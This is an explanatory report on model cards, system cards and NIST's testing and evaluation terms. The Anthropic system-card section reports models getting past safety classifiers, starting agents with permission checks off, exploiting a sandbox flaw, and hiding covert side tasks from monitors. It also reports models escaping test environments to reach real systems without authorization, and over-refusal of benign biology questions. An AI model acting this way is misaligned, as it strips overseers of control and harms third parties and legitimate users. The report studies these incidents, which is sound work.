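# Model Cards, System Cards and NIST's Approach to AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation

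## What are model cards and system cards, and why were they introduced?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model to explain what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A system card also covers the safeguards and the product around the model, and usually includes the developer's own assessment of the risks. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2018 with small, single-purpose programs in mind, such as one that detects smiles in photographs. System cards followed in 2022, and companies such as OpenAI now publish them to describe new general-purpose models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards, is drafting a standard for what such documents should contain.

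The two names reflect the difference between a model and a system. A model is a trained network, which consists of an architecture (the layout of its calculations) and a set of numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. People rarely use a model outside a system, which adds filters, tools, standing instructions, an interface and sometimes several other models. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4 is one of the models that have run inside it.

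Developers commonly measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A hospital or police force that buys the model will use it on different inputs, and the benchmark score doesn't guarantee how well it will perform on those.

### Models outside the conditions of their tests

By 2018 organizations were already using trained models in medicine, hiring, education and policing. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, that the documentation with these models, if there was any, told buyers very little. The faults came to light later, when people affected by the models reported them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and went on to test such products systematically. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru,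 Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports from that work that three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but got darker-skinned women wrong as much as 33% of the time. The overall accuracy of such a program can still look good if most of the test photographs show lighter-skinned men.

Other industries had run into the same problem. Safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted machine learning developers to catch such gaps before release, so they proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections. They filled in an example card for a smile detector.

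| Section | What the developer should give | What the smile detector's card gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition |
| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
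| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Results by gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting listed as relevant but untested |
| Metrics | The error measures, any decision threshold, the uncertainty in the figures | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reason for choosing them, any preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
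| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups in the data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Charts of the four error rates by group |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, risks and mitigations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

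"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not present its list of what a card should include as complete, and it lets companies withhold proprietary details, especially about training data. It is much firmer about the quantitative analyses, where developers should report results for each group and then for combinations of groups. The paper calls these unitary and intersectional results.

The reason for the second step comes from a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost in 1976, in which they accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Separate counts of women and Black employees looked fine, even though Black women had no chance of a job. Similarly, a model's error rates can look fine for women and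 for Black people but be high for Black women.

### What an average conceals in the smile detector

The smile detector gives each face a score and labels the face as smiling if the score passes 0.5. Its card reports four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labeled as smiling that are actually not smiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labeled as not smiling that actually are.

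At the 0.5 threshold, Mitchell and colleagues report overall rates between 4% and 14% for all four kinds of error. Breaking the results down by group shows two weaknesses that a reader would probably miss from the overall figures alone. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smiling" label on an older man's photograph deserves less trust. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, which means the detector misses a larger share of their smiles.

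A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide the first problem. Suppose the detector labels 1,000 photographs as smiling and 60 of those labels are wrong, a false discovery rate of 6%. If 100 of the photographs show older men and 14 of the errors are among them, the rate for older men is 14%, against about 5% for everyone else. The overall rate barely reflects this difference. A table by gender alone would group older men with younger men, and a table by age alone would group them with older women, so the table must combine gender and age to show their rate separately.

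Based on this breakdown, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests that the detector suits jobs in which finding a smile matters more than being sure there isn't one, such as an app that picks out the fun moments in an album. More training on pictures of older men might even out the errors.

However, the example card has no results by skin type, even though skin type was the factor behind the best-known failures of face software, and those failures did the most to motivate the paper. The results are missing because no public dataset of smiles came with skin-type labels, and the card includes this limitation in its caveats. A developer can only break results down by groups that somebody has recorded in the test data.

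A second sample card, for Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why a card needs a version number. The first version of the model performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. The fifth version treated the groups much more evenly. A card for either version would mislead users of the other, so "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends a new card with each release.

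Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside cards. They also assumed that the developer would first review whether the foreseeable benefits of a release outweighed the foreseeable risks, and would then publish the card with a model that had passed. The card is meant to help users use the model sensibly, not to justify its release.

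### From the model to the product around it

Model cards were one of several proposals from the same year. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the ones that come with every electronic component. The questions range from why somebody collected the data to who will maintain it. IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a voluntary declaration for a complete AI service, modeled on the declarations of conformity that telecommunications and transport suppliers already write for their products.

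The IBM proposal already contains the main argument for system cards. A speech-to-speech translation service may chain speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, while the customer sees only the input and output. Arnold and colleagues point out that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that unsafe components may be able to form a safe one. Good model cards for all three components would therefore not show how well the whole service works.

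Meta popularized the term "system card". Its February 2022 announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, gives the example of the company's image classifiers, which all predict what is in a picture. One product may use that prediction to flag harmful content, and another to recommend posts. The model card would be the same in both cases, but a mistake would have quite different consequences.

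*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, is the technical paper behind the announcement and describes the format. A system card opens with an overview page and a diagram of the components, including any human reviewers and ordinary software. The reader can click through to each component's model card, or follow a sample input step by step and perhaps change it to see what happens. Meta piloted the format on the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed and hoped that non-experts would understand the result. Procope and colleagues expected that system cards would be hard to keep current, since teams constantly retrain and replace models, and that detailed cards might help attackers.

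*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing system cards, on the grounds that risk lies at the boundary of the system and not in the model alone. That is a fair account of why people want system cards today, but it overstates the role of risk in the Meta paper. Procope and colleagues were mostly trying to explain how a complicated product works. OpenAI emphasized risk much more clearly a couple of months later.

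OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The accompanying research paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), says the risks of such models should be assessed for the particular deployment, taking into account the training data, the guardrails, the setting and who gets access. It refers readers to a separate document for that assessment, "DALL·E 2 Preview Risks and Limitations" by Pamela Mishkin and colleagues, which has the file name "system-card". A separate document made sense because the product did not run the model in the paper, but a production version that OpenAI had trained for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for safety and aesthetic quality.

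The DALL·E 2 risk document, whose opening lines are reproduced in the AI Incident Database, begins by promising initial findings on risks and on the mitigations in the "ongoing Preview". This was a change for OpenAI. According to a press article in the same database, the company had given commercial customers access to its earlier language model GPT-3 while scholars were still probing it for bias. The article also quotes the risk document's warning that merely demonstrating DALL·E 2 might spur others to invest in similar technology, a risk that error rates cannot measure.

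### The card as a case for release

The original model card was supposed to fit on two pages. OpenAI (2023) attached a much longer system card to the end of the technical report for GPT-4, its language model of March 2023. *GPT-4*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, put the card's length at 60 pages.

System cards are longer than model cards largely because they cover more general models. A smile detector has one task, with right and wrong answers, so its makers can list sensible uses in a few lines. GPT-4 writes code, gives medical information and drafts letters, and has too many possible uses to list. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is therefore organized around twelve areas of risk instead of uses, including made-up facts, disinformation, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in such areas, and acknowledged that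 its selection leaned toward English-speaking Western countries and the concerns of academics and AI firms.

The card compares two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch" had further training before release. Some of the card's most prominent figures compare GPT-4 with a predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of test prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures measure whether the safety work made the new model better behaved than the old one, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know for whom a model fails.

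In a footnote, the GPT-4 card credits model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that its analysis often covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in fiction. A model that refuses to write the sentence protects children but also hinders novelists, so some safety measures have to be built into the product.

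OpenAI also used the card to explain its decision to launch. It described the deployment as a balance between minimizing risk, enabling good uses and learning from what happens, and set out the steps it had taken since the previous August to prepare. Later that year, the *GPTV System Card* described tests of the "fitness for deployment" of OpenAI's model for interpreting images. That phrase would not have fit the original scheme, in which the card was written after the review, because here the card is the public version of the review. For a general-purpose model this is arguably more useful, since the public has an interest in the launch decision, but it also gives the company a reason to present the evidence favorably.

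Some system cards still serve the older purpose, and the terms "model card" and "system card" now overlap a good deal. Meta later published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, presenting them as a way for everyone to understand and customize what they see. They have little in common with OpenAI's cards beyond the name. OpenAI's cards also vary in emphasis. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the layers around an image generator, with one set of filters for the written request, another for uploaded pictures and a last check on the finished image. OpenAI presents the *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, as a description of the model's capabilities and risks and the safety measures for its release. Other developers call the same kind of document a model card or a safety report.

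No authority has yet standardized the terms, and a developer can publish the same facts under any of these headings or elsewhere. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found documentation scattered across white papers, the README files that accompany code, model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face, system cards and blog posts.

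## What does the system card of a leading AI model contain?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, mainly for long coding jobs, research and professional office work. It published the model's *System Card* (2026) the same day. The card is a useful example because it is long and covers most of the subjects that such documents can cover, though that does not necessarily make it a good one.

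Many of the judgments in the Opus 5.5 card are comparisons with a model only three weeks older, so a reader needs that model's card too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one trained network that the company offers under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted.

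### What each part covers

Both cards start with the most serious risks and move toward everyday misuse. The Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, and the number of pages on each topic gives an idea of where Anthropic puts its effort.

| Part | Question | Main evidence | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | What is the model, and how did Anthropic train and test it? | Anthropic's own description | 3 |
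| Risk assessment under the safety framework | Could the model help cause a catastrophe? | Expert ratings, automated tests, measures of Anthropic's research speed, some outside testing | 31 |
| Cyber | Can it attack computer systems, and do the safeguards prevent misuse? | Benchmarks, attempts to get around the safeguards | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Does it turn down harmful requests and answer harmless ones? | Test conversations | 18 |
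| Agentic safety | Is it safe when it operates a computer by itself? | Malicious tasks, planted instructions | 13 |
| Alignment | Does it behave as its developer intends? | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of use inside Anthropic, study of the network's internals | 49 |
| Model welfare | How does it describe its situation, and what does it prefer? | Interviews with the model, choices between tasks | 27 |
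| Capabilities | How well does it do useful work? | Benchmark scores, some beside competitors' | 40 |

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, on several versions of the model. One was a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a dangerous question gets no points, even if it could have answered, so the helpful-only version gives a better idea of what the model can do.

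Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset the global balance of power. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress as a sign of this last danger if it can attribute the doubling to AI. It reports no such doubling for Opus 5.5 and calls the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Outsiders can't repeat these measurements because they concern the company's own staff and projects.

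The card includes a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the outside results as consistent with its own conclusion. This is weaker than confirmation because METR did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

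Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but it makes most of its argument about misalignment in a risk report that covers all its models together and comes out on a separate schedule. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the case in numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives only the conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, without data, and refers to the report for the reasons.

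The cyber section reports test results and Anthropic's decision about safeguards. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and the older Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. The company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. It creates this margin with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block suspicious ones. A wider margin also blocks more harmless requests, a problem Anthropic says it is working on.

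Results on ordinary harmful requests were mixed. In single-question tests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Results on child safety and mental health hardly changed. As in OpenAI's card for GPT-4, the summary mostly compares the model with a predecessor, so readers learn whether the model improved but not how well it handles these requests.

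An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In these tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and borderline security work more often than any other model Anthropic compared, and it refused malicious requests least often. Both results could come from the same willingness to comply. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so these figures in the system card describe the model alone rather than the whole system.

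On a test of planning and running a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score on the same test.

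Alignment takes up the most space. The main alignment test is an automated behavioral audit, which checks Claude for bad behavior in simulated situations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, on a test that now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents.

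Simulations can miss what happens in real use, so Anthropic also monitors Claude's work inside the company. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers, and very rarely it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

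The Fable 5.1 card also contains some evidence against its own methods. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so a clean monitoring record is somewhat weaker evidence of good behavior. The card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, but this review is not independent because the model is judging an assessment of itself.

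The system card covers model welfare, which the original model cards did not. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, but often added that it might do so only because of its training. The interviews show what the model writes when asked, and its caveat is a good reason not to infer much more from them.

The capabilities part covers software, mathematics, law, healthcare and other fields. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, so scores listed side by side may come from different test set-ups. The resulting difference in scores can be small. On one science benchmark, Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's set-up and 30.0% on the public leaderboard.

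### From a threshold to a release decision

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, where CB stands for chemical and biological. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Neither definition includes a test score, so somebody has to decide which results would meet it.

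In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic relies partly on automated tests for CB-1 and states what result it would consider notable on each. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold is 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against a threshold of 0.221, the experts' average. In a third test, on the screening of DNA orders, the model met all the criteria in one of 10 cases, whereas even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires it to do so in all 10.

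At this step the reader can compare the data with a stated bar, but their meaning is less clear. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate what would work in practice.

Human experts supplied much of the other evidence. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemistry experts found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. With so few raters and such a wide spread, the chemistry ratings are weak evidence. The finding most relevant to CB-2 is that no expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models at the world-leading level.

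One exercise suggests the opposite. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The biologists on two teams were specialists in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

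Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This looks a good deal like the substitution that the CB-2 definition describes, although five teams is a small sample and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily among the best in the world. The result deserves more attention than a list of the model's weaknesses would suggest.

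Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only someone with real expertise would catch. Reviewers' observations support this list. They noted, for example, over-optimistic first plans and figures that turned out to be guesses. But whether these weaknesses keep the model below CB-2 is Anthropic's judgment, and a reader cannot work out how much the model would have to improve to change it.

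The CB-1 decision is closer to a precaution than a finding. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. This is too firm, because Anthropic later writes that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes more carefully that it "treats" the model as having these capabilities. The difference matters little in practice because the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic says that in such cases it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

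For Opus 5.5, Anthropic largely carried over the CB-2 judgment. It reports that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2, which leaves open whether it improved on others. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so a negative finding in an older card may be based on a slightly different threshold.

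The safeguards come last. For CB-1, Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers in real time, controls who gets exemptions, pays people who report flaws, prepares quick responses to jailbreaks and protects the model's parameters from theft. It believes these measures make the catastrophic risk low, "but still not negligible".

Despite the "no" on CB-2, Anthropic limited access to advanced biology that could be used for good or harm, first for Mythos 5.1's predecessor and then for later models, including Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 has the same class of safeguards as Fable 5.1, and earlier Opus models launched without them. The release decision therefore rested on a general sense of how capable the model was, as well as on the formal answer.

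These restrictions hinder legitimate users. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" in Anthropic's standard tests. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, got very different results with its own set of 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the benign and borderline questions on October 29. A week later it answered 56.7%, and it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones.

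The two sources don't strictly contradict each other, since they used different prompts. SecureBio also attributes the change to blocks by the surrounding system, not to the model itself. A biologist choosing a product would still care about the blocks and would need a recent figure, because the card describes the safeguards as they were around launch, and they behaved quite differently about six weeks later.

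### When a card revises an earlier claim

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) repeated the company's view that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. On September 1, the Fable 5.1 card put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

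The summary doesn't name the incidents, but two disclosures from July fit the description. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own test transcripts. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

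Anthropic attributed the new rating to a set of incidents, not to a bad score for Mythos 5.1. In the behavioral audit, that model did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic deserves credit for changing a published claim and saying so in the summary, but what turned up in a search of the transcripts shows that "very low" had been too confident. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores yet and Anthropic left the rating at "low", which suggests that it doesn't base the rating on the audit alone.

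Most revisions are more mundane. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because figures in three sections were labeled with the wrong model's name. It listed the changes at the front of the document. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note which version they used.

The November 9 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 appears to keep much the same form as the 5.1 card. The section numbers cited in a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, match those of the 5.1 card from the training summary through agentic safety, and METR's findings are in the same subsection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names again refer to one underlying model. A fixed layout makes it much easier to compare releases, and Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, concentrates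 on what is new. He is far from satisfied with the content and accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about automated research.

### What the original model card asked for

Although the Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, it shortens or omits several of the items that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018.

The system card covers training data in one paragraph. Anthropic describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and says it removed duplicates, filtered the data and respected websites' instructions to crawlers. The paragraph doesn't name the datasets or give their sizes. It also omits the mix of groups in the data, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted as a minimum.

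The introduction identifies the developer, version and knowledge cutoff, but it doesn't describe the architecture or give the number of parameters. The system card has no separate section on intended uses. Instead, Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy, which prohibits some uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones.

The Fable 5.1 card departs most from the 2018 proposal on results by group, which were the proposal's main point. Its contents list has no section that breaks performance down by users' age, gender or race, or by combinations of these. The card does have related sections on political even-handedness, a benchmark for social bias in answers and two multilingual benchmarks. These mostly test whether the model treats subjects and groups fairly in what it writes. Except to some extent by language, they don't show whether it works equally well for different users.

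Part of the reason is that a general-purpose model, unlike the smile detector, has no single error rate to break down by group. But a developer could still pick a few important uses and compare results across groups. Anthropic, for instance, already tests Claude on medical questions, and could check whether the answers get worse when someone who writes poor English asks the same question.

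## What does NIST mean by testing, evaluation, verification and validation?

NIST distinguishes between testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which it shortens to TEVV. The differences matter to anyone who wants to act on a published score, because a product can pass verification and still fail validation. Anthropic's system cards, for example, combine benchmark scores, expert ratings, simulated scenarios and monitoring records, which readers can easily mistake for the same kind of evidence.

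### Where TEVV fits in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary, general guide to handling the risks of AI, meant for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, following a 2020 law. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies throughout. Map covers working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it may affect. Measure covers analyzing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding which ones to deal with first and how. TEVV belongs mostly to Measure, but it depends on Map because choosing sensible test cases requires knowing where people will use the system.

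Under the framework, TEVV continues throughout a system's life, with different groups responsible at each stage. Designers check their assumptions about the data and the intended setting before anyone builds a model. The developers who build the model also assess it. At deployment, the people who integrate it into a product check the complete system, including whether users can work with it and whether it complies with the law. Operators then monitor the system, track errors and incidents, and retest it after updates. In NIST's view, the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it.

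NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offers version 1.0, along with a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another supplement on critical infrastructure.

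These deletions don't concern TEVV directly, but they may affect what evaluators look for. Version 1.0 lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the breakdowns by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards are one way to measure such bias. It is unclear whether the revision will change that item.

### How the four terms fit together

In July 2025, NIST published the outline of a separate standard on TEVV as a step toward a zero draft, a full proposal that NIST writes and then hands to a standards body. NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines the four terms as shown below. The definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management.

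| Term | Meaning | What the evaluator needs | NIST's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria | Documented criteria and a clear method, with or without numbers | An organization compares software vendors |
| Verification | An evaluation of whether a product meets the specification its builders worked to | The specification | A supplier wants confirmation that its system meets the client's specifications |
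| Validation | An evaluation of whether a product meets the requirements of a particular intended use | Knowledge of the use, the setting and the user's requirements | A buyer checks that a system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure | Something measurable and a procedure that others can repeat | A system gets a score for its answers to a specified dataset |

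Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one way to carry out either of them. An evaluator could also interview users or ask experts for ratings. In one of NIST's examples, the evaluators interview users to find out what they need and then run a benchmark against those needs. Both steps are part of the evaluation, but only the benchmark is a test.

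By these definitions, Mythos 5.1's score on a virology task is a test result. The biologists' ratings of the model's help are part of an evaluation but probably not a test, because another panel might follow the same instructions and reach different ratings. The ratings can still be useful, because Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about whether a model can substitute for rare experts, and a repeatable measure of that may not exist. NIST accepts that some requirements can't be turned into criteria precise enough for verification, and CB-2 seems to be one of them. In NIST's terms, Anthropic has evaluated the model against the threshold but has not verified that the model stays below it.

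Some of these words have other meanings in AI. Engineers speak of "test time" when they run a model on new inputs, and they call the data they use to compare versions during development a "validation set". NIST accepts such overlaps as long as the context makes the meaning clear. It is more concerned about "red teaming", in which people act as attackers, because AI developers use the term inconsistently and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields.

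The definitions also make NIST's 2023 advice about separate groups hard to follow literally. If testing is one way to verify a product, the same person may be doing both at once. In its 2025 outline, NIST asks organizations to ensure that their assessors are independent, which was probably the purpose of the earlier advice.

### From an organization's objectives to a test

NIST describes evaluation as the last step in a series of decisions. An organization starts with its goals and derives requirements for the system from them. It then turns the requirements into measurable criteria, a step called operationalization, and chooses evaluation activities to match. Money, skills and technical limits restrict its choices throughout.

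Careful testing can't repair a mistake earlier in the chain. NIST gives the example of an organization that wants a secure system but defines security only for the model. Its test results will not cover the infrastructure around the model, where an attacker might get in.

The criteria should be valid, meaning they measure what the organization wants to know, and reliable, meaning repeating the measurement gives much the same result. These aims can conflict. For instance, an organization could measure user satisfaction by counting how often people rephrase a question, which a computer can do the same way every time. But the count would miss the dissatisfaction of users who silently give up. A survey gets closer to actual satisfaction, though it costs more and its results vary more.

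NIST wants evaluation reports to contain enough information for readers to interpret them consistently. Evaluators should explain how they set the objectives and who had a say, how they defined and measured each characteristic, and what procedures they followed. They should disclose what they could and couldn't measure, how accurate and uncertain the results are, and how far the results apply to other cases. NIST also asks them to explain what circumstances influenced the outcome, why they prioritized one objective over another, and how the results may become less relevant over time. It expects a longer discussion of methods than other fields may need because AI evaluations involve many debatable choices.

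A developer could follow much of this advice without running any new tests. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic did so for its test on DNA orders but not for its CB-2 decision.

### A system that passes verification and fails validation

In an invented example, a government benefits agency orders an assistant that reads incoming claims and sends each one to the right team. The agency and the supplier agree on a set of 1,000 past claims, and the contract requires the assistant to sort at least 950 of them correctly. It sorts 962 correctly, which meets the specification, so it passes verification.

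Before deploying the assistant, the staff test it on the agency's current mix of cases. They can handle one misdirected claim in ten, so the agency needs at least 90% accuracy. The assistant reaches 81%, so it has not been validated, although it has been verified.

The assistant may not have become worse between the two tests. Suppose it correctly sorts 98% of claims on typed forms but only 62% of those in handwritten letters. The agreed set contained 950 forms and 50 letters, so the assistant got 931 forms and 31 letters right, or 962 of 1,000 claims. If letters make up 47% of the agency's current claims, the overall accuracy is 0.53 × 98% + 0.47 × 62%, or about 81%. As with the smile detector, the average depends heavily on how many difficult cases the test set contains.

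Both figures are correct, and the supplier could honestly print 96.2% in a model card. The specification was wrong because the agreed test set didn't resemble the agency's mail. The agency could ask for better handling of letters or use the assistant only for typed forms. Limiting it to typed forms would change the intended use, so the agency would have to validate the assistant again, though it would probably pass. Another agency that receives only forms might find the same product adequate.

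Conversely, an assistant that sorted only 940 of the agreed claims correctly would fail verification but might still meet the needs of an agency with easier cases.

The agency could validate the assistant because it knew its own mail and how many errors its staff could handle. The developer of the language model inside the assistant probably knew neither. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model well but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. End users know their requirements but lack the developer's technical insight.

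A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore rarely validate it for all its users. The developer can validate it for a few important uses, especially in products it runs itself, but not for uses it doesn't know about. A good score on a legal or medical benchmark in a system card may help a law firm or hospital decide which models to try, but the firm or hospital still has to validate the model for its own use.

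### The limits that NIST accepts

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input the proof covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. NIST writes that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable".

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the proofs concern conventional code, not Claude or any other model. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is a precise claim about explicit instructions.

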